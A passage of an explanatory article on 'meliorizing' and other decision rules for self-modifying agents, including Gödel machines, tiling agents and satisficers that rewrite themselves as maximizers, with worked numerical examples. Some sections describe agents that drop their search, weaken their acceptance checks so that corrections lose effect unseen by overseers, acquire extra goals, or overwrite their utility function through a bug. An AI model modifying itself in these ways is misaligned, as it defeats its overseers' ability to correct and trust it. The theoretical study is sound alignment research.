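# Meliorizing and self-replacement: why an agent that swaps to a better-looking program may stop improving

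## Maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing: three rules for a self-modifying agent

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change its own code, including the code that decides which changes to make. Most of the theory about such agents concerns idealized programs. The best known is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It runs an ordinary problem-solving program while searching for a rewrite of itself that it can prove worthwhile. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses a looser version called "meliorizing", in which the agent keeps its current program until it finds a better one, then switches. But the better program may be one that never improves again, so the agent can take a small gain and lose every larger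 one it would have found later.

An agent, in this literature, is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and a higher number means a more desirable outcome. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability under that option, and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

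An option with even odds of yielding a utility of 10 or 2 has an expected utility of 6. Options can be single actions, long plans or entire programs, and programs matter most for a self-modifying agent.

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that having the option to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that this result fails for bounded agents, whose reasoning is imperfect. They add that self-modification is hard to rule out, because an agent can also cause it indirectly by influencing its operator or exploiting a bug. The agents worth studying are therefore those with limited computing power, which have to choose before they have worked everything out.

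### Handing over to a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat self-modification as building a second agent. In their theory, an agent that edits its own code does the same thing as one that writes a new program, starts it and switches itself off. They take this approach partly because a ban on internal edits would achieve little, since the agent could build an outside program that contains the forbidden change. In these terms, the agent has a running program and comes across a candidate program. Replacing the running program with the candidate is a swap, and the program that runs afterwards is the successor.

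"Tiling" in the paper's title refers to a chain of such swaps, in which each agent approves a successor much like itself and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The "Löbian obstacle" comes from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, which implies that a consistent formal system of ordinary strength can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent therefore can't easily prove that a successor with the same axioms will draw only true conclusions. The first half of the paper deals with this problem. Section 8, near the end, discusses how an agent with little computing time should choose at all.

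A self-modifying program has to split its processor time between two jobs, and Schmidhuber makes the split explicit. His machine's initial program gives a fixed fraction of its time to the acting policy, a subprogram that turns inputs from the environment into outputs. Its designers may use any known problem-solving method for this. The remaining time goes to the searcher, which looks for rewrites of the program. In a factory robot, the acting policy would move the arm while the searcher tried out ideas for a better control program.

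In Schmidhuber's design, one variable holds the candidate program, and a single bit, initially 0, triggers the switch to it. When the bit becomes 1, control passes to the candidate and nothing can stop the transfer. The candidate can then overwrite any part of the machine, including the searcher, except what only the hardware or the environment can set, such as the clock and the inputs. It can leave the searcher unchanged, speed it up, or delete it and spend all the machine's time acting.

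### Maximizing

A maximizing agent computes the expected utility (EU) of every available option and picks one with the highest EU, so EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for its choice a and every available option b.

Maximizing takes a lot of computation because the agent must consider every option. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that acts optimally in a very wide range of environments, needs unlimited computing time, as Schmidhuber notes. Hutter also devised a bounded version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. A long setup phase first removes programs that can't prove a lower bound on their own reward. In each cycle, the agent then runs all the remaining programs and acts on the one with the highest rating. There may be 2^l of them. With l = 100, about a dozen characters of text, that is roughly 1.3·10^30 programs for one action.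 A computer running a billion of them per second would need about 4·10^13 years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

A bounded agent can't follow "take the best" exactly, even if it treats the results of calculations it hasn't run as uncertain and maximizes expected utility given that uncertainty. This approach has some merit. A farmer who doesn't know next month's weather can still maximize by sowing whatever does best on average, and economists have worked out when further search is worthwhile. But the agent has to spend computing time on those probabilities too, and with 10^30 options it can't even list them all.

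### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon proposed "satisficing" as an alternative to maximizing for agents with limited abilities. A satisficing agent has a fixed threshold θ and may take any option a with EU(a) ≥ θ. It can stop looking as soon as it finds one, so it doesn't have to evaluate every option.

Unfortunately the rule permits a great deal. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example the agent has a threshold of 2·10^15, and it has found an action that guarantees 10^16, five times what it needs. It may then decide to roll dice: with probability 0.3 it takes the good action, with probability 0.6 it does nothing, and with probability 0.1 it destroys 10^16 units of utility. The sum is

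0.3 · 10^16 + 0.6 · 0 − 0.1 · 10^16 = 2 · 10^15,

which meets the threshold exactly. A satisficing agent needn't behave like this, of course. It could just as well take the sure 10^16. The complaint is that the rule gives it no reason to prefer the sure thing, so anyone who relies on the agent is relying on luck, or on some further rule that nobody has written down.

A stricter threshold reduces the waste but doesn't eliminate it. Arbital's *Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)*, an entry on a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, gives an example with a threshold of 0.95 and a policy worth 0.98. The agent can still mix in a policy worth nothing, with a probability of about 3%. To set a strict threshold, the designer also has to know beforehand roughly how much utility is achievable, because no option qualifies if the threshold is too high.

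Self-modification makes the problem worse, because a satisficing agent approves any successor that it expects to reach θ, and a maximizing successor would presumably reach it. The agent may therefore turn itself into a maximizer, and whatever its designers had established about satisficing agents would no longer apply. Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent, because a satisficing agent can approve another satisficing agent, but not reflectively stable, because nothing makes the agent keep satisficing.

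### Meliorizing

A meliorizing agent runs one program, p. When its searcher finds a candidate q, the agent switches to q if EU(q) > EU(p). Otherwise it discards q and keeps running p.

It compares two numbers. It needs no list of all possible programs and no advance estimate of how much utility is attainable, since its standard is whatever it already has, and that standard rises with every swap. The dice-rolling plan shows the difference. An agent that already holds the plan worth 10^16 turns down the mixture worth 2·10^15. An agent that so far has only "do nothing", worth 0, would accept the mixture if it came up first, and would drop it again when the plan worth 10^16 appeared. (This assumes that it is still looking, and that the dice haven't yet come up for destruction.)

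A participant at MIRI's April 2013 workshop proposed the name "meliorizing" for the Gödel machine's swapping rule, and it appeared in print in section 8 of the paper. The name suits that machine reasonably well. The Gödel machine also compares only two options, rewriting its program immediately and leaving it as it is, though it requires a proof and has its own way of valuing the option of leaving the program alone.

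Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered meliorizing the most promising of the three rules for a bounded agent, because such an agent can follow it, unlike maximizing, and it doesn't permit gratuitous waste, as satisficing does. But they didn't consider it finished. When Yudkowsky (2013) announced the draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he called Schmidhuber's swapping criterion "underspecified". He didn't elaborate, but one gap is easy to find. The definition above contains the term EU(p), the expected utility of the program that is already running. If p includes a searcher, part of its value lies in programs that nobody has found yet. The definition leaves open whether the agent should count that value and how it could estimate it with the computing time it has. If the agent leaves it out, the rule will approve a program that saves a thousand people from an asteroid and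 then shuts down, even when further search might have saved everyone.

Arbital also objects to meliorizing for a reason similar to one it gives against satisficing. A meliorizing agent can approve a successor that also meliorizes, but if it expects higher utility from becoming another kind of agent, its rule requires that change. This seems less damning than it does for satisficing, because the agent changes its rule only for something it expects to do better. Still, a meliorizing agent may not go on meliorizing. The entry leaves finding a better rule as an open problem, under the placeholder name "other-izer".

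### Melioration in psychology

Psychologists were using a very similar word decades earlier for something else. Richard Herrnstein and William Vaughan set out "melioration" in 1980 as a theory of how people and animals divide their time among options they face again and again. Its central quantity is the local rate of reinforcement: the reward someone has actually had from an option, divided by the time they spent on it. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives the formal version for two options. If p₁ is the share of choices that go to option 1, and v₁ and v₂ are the local rates, then

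dp₁/dt = f(v₁ − v₂),

where f is a strictly increasing function with f(0) = 0. Behaviour drifts towards whichever option has paid better per unit of time, and the drift stops when the two rates are equal. At that point the shares of time match the shares of reward, a regularity that psychologists had already observed and named the matching law. The theory is loose in one place. According to *The active time model of concurrent choice*, it doesn't fix the stretch of time over which to measure a "local" rate, and the simulations in that paper try windows of 15, 30 and 60 time units.

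Always choosing the option with the higher local rate of reward can lower total reward when each choice changes later rewards. LibreTexts' *Behavioral Economics* gives the example of someone who chooses every evening between television and a video game, where the pleasure of each depends on how often they have picked it before. In an invented numerical example, let p be the share of recent choices that went to option A. A gives a reward of 10 − 8p and B gives 8 − 8p. A always gives 2 more than B, so a person who follows the local rate drifts to A until p = 1 and gets 2 each time. Someone who always chose B would get 8 each time.

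Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, argued that people reliably make choices of this sort in ways that are worse by their own preferences, and suggested exercise, saving and lottery tickets as examples. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, studied such choices in the laboratory. Volunteers worked for money in six procedures where every choice earned a guaranteed payment, but the speed or size of the payment depended on the volunteer's earlier choices.

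*Melioration as rational choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013) describes Herrnstein's melioration as myopic because it ignores what an action does to future utility. MIRI's rule doesn't have this flaw, since expected utility already includes such effects. An agent following MIRI's rule with the plan "always A", worth 2 per choice, would swap at once if it found "always B", worth 8. Its flaw is narrower and concerns what happens to its own search. The two uses also differ in purpose, since Herrnstein was describing how creatures behave, while Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for a rule that an agent ought to follow. Nobody seems to have documented any connection between them, and Arbital's entry doesn't mention Herrnstein.

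### Natural selection and hill climbing

A much closer relative comes from biology. In *Constraints on Perfection*, a chapter of his 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins proposed "meliorizing", from the Latin *melior*, "better", as a sensible middle way between optimizing and satisficing. He thought "satisficing" was wrong for living things because they compete, and doing just enough to stay alive doesn't win a competition. "Optimizing" suggested the best design an engineer could conceive, but natural selection only favors the better of the alternatives that happen to be present. It can't pass up a slightly useful mutation now to be well placed for a superior one later.

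Dawkins illustrates this with the bat's wing. He supposes that feathers would have served bats better than flaps of skin, and that their ancestors could have evolved feathers given enough time. In this scenario, mutations towards skin flaps appeared first, and by the time any feather mutation came along, the lineage had gone too far with skin to turn back. The example closely resembles MIRI's worry, which came thirty years later. There is no record of whether the workshop participant had read Dawkins, and two people could easily have coined the word independently because its Latin root is so plain.

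Dawkins connects this with Sewall Wright's "adaptive landscape", in which height stands for fitness and selection drives a population uphill to the nearest peak, even if a higher one stands across a valley. Programmers call the same procedure hill climbing. The search starts at some solution, moves to a higher neighbouring one, and repeats this until no neighbour is higher. A meliorizing agent also accepts only improvements, but its searcher may propose any program, however unlike the present one, so a valley between two peaks is not in itself an obstacle.

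The other, more important difference is that each swap also replaces a meliorizing agent's method of looking for improvements. A hill climber keeps the same method as it moves, so it stops only when there is no higher ground nearby. A meliorizing agent can stop while there are still better programs nearby, because the last program it switched to doesn't look for them.

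## What a swap can destroy

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate this failure with an asteroid heading for Earth. Under the agent's current plan, all 7 billion people will die. The searcher then finds a candidate program that would save 1,000 of them but make no further improvements. If utility is the number of lives saved, the current plan is worth 0 and the candidate is worth 1,000, so the agent swaps. After that, it no longer searches for a way to save the other 6,999,999,000 people.

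The agent applied the rule as written, and it valued the candidate correctly, because a program that never improves is worth exactly what its present plan achieves. But it was wrong to value its current plan at 0. That value is right only if the plan stays the same until the impact, and the agent was still trying to improve it.

So the current program has two values. Its frozen value is the expected utility of following the current plan with no further improvement. The value of waiting is the expected utility of keeping the current program, including whatever its searcher may later find. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the searcher finds a way to deflect the asteroid in time, and that otherwise it finds nothing. The frozen value is still 0, but the value of waiting is

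0.001 · 7,000,000,000 = 7,000,000 lives,

which is 7,000 times what the candidate offers. On these assumptions the agent should accept the candidate only if it puts the chance of a deflection below one in seven million.

An agent might still use the frozen value because it is much easier to estimate. The agent can simulate its current plan, but it can't simulate ideas that its searcher hasn't had yet. (Schmidhuber's condition for a swap does count later finds, at the price of requiring a proof about them.)

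*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes a related distinction between two kinds of forecast. In the paper's model, each action both affects the world and selects the policy that will choose the next action. A "realistic" forecast takes every such change of policy into account. An "ignorant" forecast assumes that the original policy will go on choosing, whatever the agent has changed. The frozen value similarly leaves out later changes to the program. But an ignorant agent overlooks the effects of a change it is making now, while an agent that relies on the frozen value overlooks the changes it would make later if it kept its current program.

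In an extreme case, the agent swaps to a program that never improves again. A swap can also leave the searcher running but damage something else that later improvements depend on.

### Losing the searcher

Suppose a factory robot with 1,000 hours of work left sorts 100 parts an hour and gives a fifth of its processor time to its searcher. A candidate program deletes the searcher, gives all the processor time to the arm and sorts 110 parts an hour. The frozen value of the current program is 100,000 parts and the candidate is worth 110,000, so the robot swaps.

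The whole gain in this example comes from deleting the searcher. This should happen often, because search uses processor time and the frozen value doesn't include the benefit of anything the search finds. A copy of the current program without its searcher will score higher wherever the extra time is useful. An agent that went strictly by frozen values would therefore delete its searcher almost as soon as it considered doing so.

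Now suppose that if the robot keeps its searcher, there is a probability p that the searcher will find, after 200 hours, a program that sorts 150 parts an hour. If the robot discards the candidate and waits, it can expect to sort 100,000 + 40,000p parts, which is more than 110,000 if p is greater than 1/4.

Schmidhuber expects a Gödel machine, in most cases, to keep its proof search and either speed up parts of it or change the order in which it tries proofs. Doubling the speed of one subroutine, for instance, takes a negligible part of a long lifetime, and the machine may be able to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating exact utilities.

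### Losing part of the searcher's power

A successor may keep its searcher but give it less time. One of the simplest changes on Schmidhuber's list is to divide time differently between the searcher and the acting policy. If the robot cut the searcher's share from a fifth to a twentieth, a search that would have taken 200 hours would take 800. The robot would then find the better program with only 200 hours of work left.

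An agent can also lose the ability to learn from its evidence, which is harder to notice. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyses an agent that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change raises its immediate utility. This is essentially the meliorizing rule with a proof requirement. In the paper's example, a program learns to classify points on a line as plus or minus, using the sign of a polynomial at each point as its answer. The program may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever doing so increases its utility on the data it has.

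A polynomial of degree d can match any pattern of pluses and minuses on d + 1 points. A program that has reached degree 9 can therefore fit ten data points perfectly even if their labels came from coin tosses, so its perfect score is no evidence that it will label an eleventh point correctly. Each increase in degree looked like an improvement, but together they left the program with no grounds for trusting what it learns from ten examples.

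Wang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A standard guarantee in learning theory is that, given enough examples, a learner will very probably find a predictor nearly as good as the best one available to it, whatever distribution the examples come from. They prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the predictors it could ever reach, taken together. Capacity means, roughly, the largest number of points that the predictors can label in every possible way. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the number of examples.

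The theorem assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, and it is about worst cases. A learner that loses the guarantee may still do well on the data it receives, as large neural networks often do. The theorem also concerns learning rather than search, but most searchers have to learn from test results which candidates are better. A searcher that can fit any set of results can't distinguish a good candidate from a lucky one.

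### Losing the swapping rule

The rule for accepting candidates is part of the program, so a swap can replace it. Suppose a program that plans routes for delivery vans tests each candidate on 1,000 simulated days before swapping. It finds a candidate whose routes are 2% better but which tests its own candidates on only ten days. The program accepts this candidate because its routes are better, and so replaces the 1,000-day test with the ten-day one.

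The successor keeps searching, but its swaps are now much less reliable. Suppose it finds a program that is 1% worse, and the daily difference between the two varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the worse program will look better on a ten-day test about one time in four. On a 1,000-day test, this would almost never happen.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues more generally that an agent able to edit which changes it accepts can keep up its short-term performance while later corrections lose their effect. Anyone watching the vans would see only that the routes had improved.

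An agent may also give up its rule for a different one, since meliorizing and satisficing are, in Arbital's terms, reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. The Alignment Forum's entry on *reflective stability* gives making paperclips as an example of a stable goal, because an agent that cares only about paperclips builds only successors that also care about paperclips. Any other kind would presumably make fewer. The vocabulary isn't fully settled, and a later project description, *seeking collaborators*, uses "reflective consistency" as another name for the whole problem of when agents preserve their properties through self-modification.

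Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the best-known argument that satisficing is unstable. He considers an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips, and is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A maximizer therefore yields at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. If reaching an expected nine paperclips takes a complicated strategy and rewriting itself is simple, the easiest option for the satisficer is to become a maximizer and leave the strategy to its successor.

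A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is nine paperclips, goes on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so before the toss her expected result is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would wait for the 10 and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she has to rewrite herself before the toss to meet her target.

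On the same show, a meliorizer with nothing would take the 9 because it beats 0, and the offers would stop. If she foresees this before the toss, she compares 8.5 with 9, and her own rule requires her to become a maximizer.

Other commenters objected to the title's claim that satisficers "want" to change. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to rewrite itself, though nothing stops it either. One commenter put the target inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond 9 add no utility, which removes the incentive to become a maximizer. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that their dispute was mostly about words. Another objection was that Sally could choose her whole strategy in advance and stick to it. This would also get her to 9, but she would be behaving like a maximizer without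 having rewritten anything.

An agent that becomes a maximizer loses nothing by its own standard. Sally gains half a paperclip, but whoever was relying on her to be a satisficer loses. Arbital's "other-izer" problem is to find a decision rule without this weakness. An agent with limited computing power must be able to follow the rule, and people must find it acceptable in an AI built for limited tasks. The rule must also be reflectively consistent and should preferably be stable. An adjustable setting for how hard the agent optimizes would also help.

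The problem seems to be that satisficers and meliorizers judge a successor only by its expected results. A satisficer will accept any decision rule with good enough expected results, and a meliorizer will accept any with better ones. To be stable, a rule must either have the best expected results by its own standard or also take into account how the successor makes decisions. The second option requires specifying which ways of deciding are acceptable, and the agent may have to reject real improvements.

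### Losing the exact goal

In section 5 of their paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an agent with a goal G that builds a successor. The successor must achieve both G and an arbitrary addition B, which they call a barnacle. The original agent doesn't object to the barnacle, because every action that achieves both G and B also achieves G.

Suppose a courier robot's goal is to deliver a parcel by noon, and it succeeds on 90% of days. It finds a candidate program with a better route planner that counts a delivery as a success only if the robot also passes the old lighthouse. This program would deliver on time 93% of days, and the same planner without the lighthouse condition would do so 96% of days. A maximizer that knew of both would choose the version without the condition. A meliorizer that finds the lighthouse version first will accept it because it improves on the current program.

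The lighthouse requirement is then very hard to remove. When the successor's searcher finds the 96% version, the successor judges it by its own goal. That goal gives no value to routes that don't pass the lighthouse, so the successor rejects the better planner. The original robot lost 3 percentage points without noticing, and its successor will resist recovering them. Further swaps could add more required landmarks.

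An agent that accepts anything better than what it has can accept a successor with a different goal, provided the successor serves the old goal somewhat better than the agent does now. This seems to contradict a well-known result in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which shows that an agent that judges possible changes by its present utility function will not choose to modify that function. Similarly, a Gödel machine may change its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standard. But Hibbard's agent picks the best of all its options, and the best option for G rarely includes a pointless B.

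An agent that picks its best option can still lose its goal if it judges the future with the wrong utility function. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. This result is perfect under the new utility function but poor under the old one, because the agent no longer has any reason to win. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

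### When an agent should stop improving

In some environments, an agent does best to delete its searcher. Schmidhuber describes a case in which reward "is maximized by becoming dumb". The task is to repeat one rewarding action, such as pressing a lever, forever and as fast as possible. Once the machine is pressing as fast as it can, there is no better program to find, and running a searcher would only take time away from pressing. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the searcher.

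He also describes how a machine might get to that point. Its initial acting policy is Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, which must finish a very long setup phase before it acts. With suitable axioms about the lever, a short proof shows that the machine should break off the setup and start pressing. But if the axioms were wrong and the lever wore out after a year, a machine that had deleted its searcher would keep pressing it.

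A task can also end. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and check the first proof. After that, the machine can gain nothing by improving.

Cases with deadlines are less clear-cut. In Schmidhuber's supermarket example, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, and if it doesn't leave now it will go hungry. It should make a small rewrite that sends it to the shop but leaves its searcher unchanged, and settle the details of the route and its plans for tomorrow later. In the asteroid case too, the agent should start saving the 1,000 people if their rescue can't wait, and keep looking for a way to save everybody else. The swap does so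 much harm because the candidate combines a useful plan with an end to all searching.

### When a swap is a mistake

A swap is a mistake when the value of waiting is higher than the expected utility of the candidate. The loss of future improvements can make a swap a mistake only if the agent cannot undo it, the successor lacks a searcher as good as the old one, and the old searcher had a fair chance of finding something better in the time left. A successor with an equally good searcher can make the later discoveries itself, and an agent that can return to its old program loses only the time before it switches back.

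A Gödel machine has no built-in way to undo a swap. Some of Schmidhuber's earlier learning programs did, through a procedure he calls the success-story algorithm. From time to time, it reviews the changes a program has made to itself and undoes any that, according to the program's record, weren't followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. It would undo a swap that made the agent perform worse, but probably not the sorting robot's swap, since the robot does go from 100 parts an hour to 110 and there is no record of the 150 it might have reached.

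Waiting, by contrast, is often easy to reverse. The estimate above, that the robot should keep its searcher if p is more than one in four, assumed that it discards the candidate for good. It could keep the candidate on file instead and switch to it after 200 hours if the search has failed. Let the current program sort a parts an hour, the candidate b and the hoped-for program c. If the search takes s hours and T hours of work remain, waiting is better when

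p · (c − b) · (T − s) > (b − a) · s.

The left side is the expected gain from the better program, and the right side is what the robot gives up by not using the candidate during the search. With the figures above, the inequality is 32,000p > 2,000, so the robot should wait if p is more than one in sixteen. In the asteroid case, the agent gives up nothing by waiting if the plan for the 1,000 people would work just as well next week.

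The less time remains, the likelier success must be to justify waiting. With 300 hours of work left, the robot needs at least an even chance. With 250 hours left, even a certain discovery would only just make up for the wait, and with any less the robot should delete its searcher at once. An agent could work this out quickly if it knew p, c and s, but they describe a program it hasn't found yet.

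## Schmidhuber's argument that swapping must beat waiting

A Gödel machine deals with this problem by swapping only after it proves that running the candidate now has higher expected utility than keeping the current program with its searcher still running. It doesn't need exact values for p, c and s, only a proof that together they don't make waiting the better choice. Schmidhuber concludes that every swap such a machine makes is "globally optimal", though what that means depends on details of the design.

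### The machine and its axioms

The machine runs in time steps t = 1, 2, 3, ..., T, where T is the end of its life and may or may not be known in advance. At each step the hardware carries out one elementary operation. The state s(t) is the string of bits containing everything in storage at time t, both programs and data. Env(t) is the state of the environment at time t, which the machine may know only in part.

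Seven parts of the bit string have names. *time* holds the clock and *x* the latest input. *y* holds the output, such as a control signal for a robot arm. *p* holds the running program, whose first version, p(1), contains the initial acting policy and the initial searcher. The searcher uses the other three. *proof* holds the proof it is writing, *switchprog* holds the candidate, and *switchbit* is the bit that triggers the swap. The candidate is a program that carries out a rewrite, which need not replace all of *p*.

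Bas Steunebrink, who was building a Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's group, told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, that the scheduler that runs the acting policy and the searcher side by side could be counted as a third part. The searcher can rewrite the scheduler too.

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms, and p(1) contains six kinds:

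- Hardware axioms describe how the stored bits change from one step to the next. One of them might describe how the processor moves on to the next instruction unless the program tells it to jump elsewhere.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each computation and action, and specify which inputs count as reward or punishment. In one example, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
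- Environment axioms contain whatever the designers know about how inputs depend on outputs. They can be as weak as the assumption that the inputs follow some computable probability distribution, or strong enough to predict every input.
- Uncertainty axioms are the ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and statistics.
- Initial-state axioms describe what was in storage at the start, including p(1) itself.
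- Utility axioms define the goal.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because it can include a routine that prints the program's own text.

The usual utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here r(t) and r(T) are the rewards at the present and final steps, and E_μ is the average over possible futures, weighted by a probability distribution μ that comes from the environment axioms. The bar means "given the present state of the machine and its environment". Designers can choose another function, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time.

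This function lets a machine accept a loss now for a gain later. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a life of 100 years that spends 10 years building itself faster hardware. If it earned no reward during those 10 years, its lifetime reward would still increase as long as the new hardware raised its yearly reward by more than a ninth for the other 90.

### From a proof to a swap

The searcher doesn't write proofs directly. It runs short programs called proof techniques, each of which writes a proof, and it tries them in an order that favours some over others. A search that ends in a swap goes like this:

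1. A proof technique puts a candidate into switchprog.
2. It builds up a proof line by line. Each line is an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule of inference, or an observation of the machine's own storage. The technique can add lines only through a few built-in instructions, which reject invalid steps, so the proof never contains a mistake in reasoning.
3. It calls an instruction named check, which looks at the last line of the proof. If that line isn't a target theorem, nothing happens.
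4. If it is, check tests whether there is still time to set switchbit before t₁, the moment that the target theorem refers to. If not, check gives up.
5. Otherwise check sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog. The initial program has no other way of setting the bit or starting the candidate.

The unusual part of step 2 is that the machine can add observations to a proof. It may read part of its storage and record as a theorem that these bits had this value at this time, without deriving it from the initial state. This lets the machine run a program and use the result, which is sometimes the fastest way to find out what the program will output. But some of the bits may change while the machine is reading them, so the instruction first checks whether they will and, if so, adds nothing to the proof.

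Steunebrink ran into the same difficulty. He told Muehlhauser that automated reasoning methods commonly assume their data stay fixed while they work, but here the data include the reasoner's own changing state. His experimental system, Sleight, divides its operation into tiny blocks and can interrupt itself between any two blocks, about 50 million times a second on a desktop computer. This let a program choose when to inspect itself. In 2013, though, he was still working on a formal description of Sleight that the system itself could use, and the Gödel machine was unfinished.

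### The target theorem

The statement that the machine must prove before a swap is

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set to this value". Both sides describe the same machine in the same environment at the same moment, except for one bit. The bit is 1 on the left, so the candidate takes over, and 0 on the right, so the current program keeps running. The formula means that the machine's expected reward over the rest of its life is higher if it swaps at t₁ than if it doesn't.

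Let S be the left side, the utility of swapping, and W the right side. W is the value of waiting, not the frozen value, because the program that keeps running when the bit is 0 still has its searcher. In the asteroid example, W is far higher than S, so the target theorem is false, and a machine that proves only true statements will reject the candidate.

The formula refers to a particular moment because the comparison changes as the machine's remaining lifetime shrinks. Finishing a proof and carrying out a swap also take time. The utility function counts that time, so a candidate can fail just because switching to it takes too long.

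### Why a proved swap beats waiting

Schmidhuber saw that this condition looks greedy. The target theorem is about one candidate, and a machine that takes the first one to pass might seem likely to get stuck with a mediocre program before finding a better one. His reply is the Global Optimality Theorem, Theorem 4.1 in later versions of the paper. It assumes a consistent set of axioms and a utility function that can be stated formally. Under these assumptions, if the machine swaps after proving a target theorem, starting the candidate has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one.

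The argument begins with the case where the machine doesn't swap. The current program p then stays in place and its searcher goes on producing candidates and proofs, because by design nothing replaces p before switchbit becomes 1.

The utility u sums reward over the whole remaining life, whichever program is running. If the searcher would find an excellent program next week and prove that the agent should swap to it, W today includes that program's reward, along with the low reward collected until then. W therefore covers every later candidate, possibly infinitely many, but each adds to W only to the extent that the searcher would actually find it, prove its target theorem and run it in the time left.

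Finally, the machine swaps only when it has proved S > W. If S > W is true, swapping is worth more than waiting, even though the value of waiting already includes all those later candidates.

The conclusion nearly restates the target theorem. The argument depends mostly on how W is defined, and little remains to prove once "not swapping" means "searching on". Zhang, in *Godel Machines*, remarks that assuming a searcher can compute this expected utility "almost feels like cheating". The machine needs to prove only which side is larger, but that can still be very hard when one side depends on discoveries nobody has made.

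The last step of the published proof is by contradiction. According to this argument, if the candidate were not the "best", the searcher could not prove that running it brings more expected reward than discarding it, assuming the axioms are consistent. Since the searcher did prove this, the candidate must be the best.

"Not provable" follows from "not the best" if "not the best" means that waiting is worth at least as much as swapping (W ≥ S). The target theorem S > W is then false, and a machine that proves only true statements can't prove it. It would not follow if "best" meant the best program there is, because a better program may exist and still not be worth waiting for.

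Axioms can be consistent and still be wrong about the world. Consistency guarantees only that they never lead to both a statement and its opposite, so if W ≥ S follows from them, S > W doesn't. Suppose the axioms include the claim that the processor never overheats. The machine may then prove that it should swap to a program that works the processor harder, and burn out an hour later. The proof guarantees that swapping beats waiting according to the axioms, but this holds in reality only if the axioms are right about whatever affects the comparison. Schmidhuber notes that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that the most realistic Gödel machine may be one that proves statements true only with a certain probability.

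### A better program that isn't worth the wait

Take a machine with 100 hours left whose current program earns 10 points an hour. It has found candidate A, which earns 15 an hour and never searches again. There is also a program B, which earns 20 an hour. The current searcher would need some number of hours, h, to find B and prove that it should swap to it, and would find nothing else in the meantime. Swapping to A now is worth

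S = 15 · 100 = 1,500 points,

and waiting for B is worth

W = 10h + 20 · (100 − h) = 2,000 − 10h points.

| Hours until the searcher finds B | Swapping to A now (S) | Waiting for B (W) | Is the target theorem for A true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,500 | 1,600 | No |
| 50 | 1,500 | 1,500 | No, the two are equal |
| 60 | 1,500 | 1,400 | Yes |

B is the better program in every row. If finding B takes 60 hours, the target theorem for A is still true, and a machine with strong enough axioms may prove it and swap to A. A machine that waited for B would earn more per hour after hour 60, but would end its life with 100 fewer points than the machine that swapped.

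A deletes the proof searcher, and in this example it should. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) explicitly extends the claim of global optimality to rewrites that destroy the searcher. If B is 40 hours away, deleting the searcher is a mistake, and the target theorem for that rewrite is false.

Now add a third program, A+, which earns 15 an hour like A but keeps the searcher. Suppose B is 60 hours away, and the searcher would come across A+ within an hour if the machine ignored A. Waiting then brings 10 points in the first hour, 15 an hour for the next 59 hours and 20 an hour for the last 40:

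W = 10 + 885 + 800 = 1,695 points.

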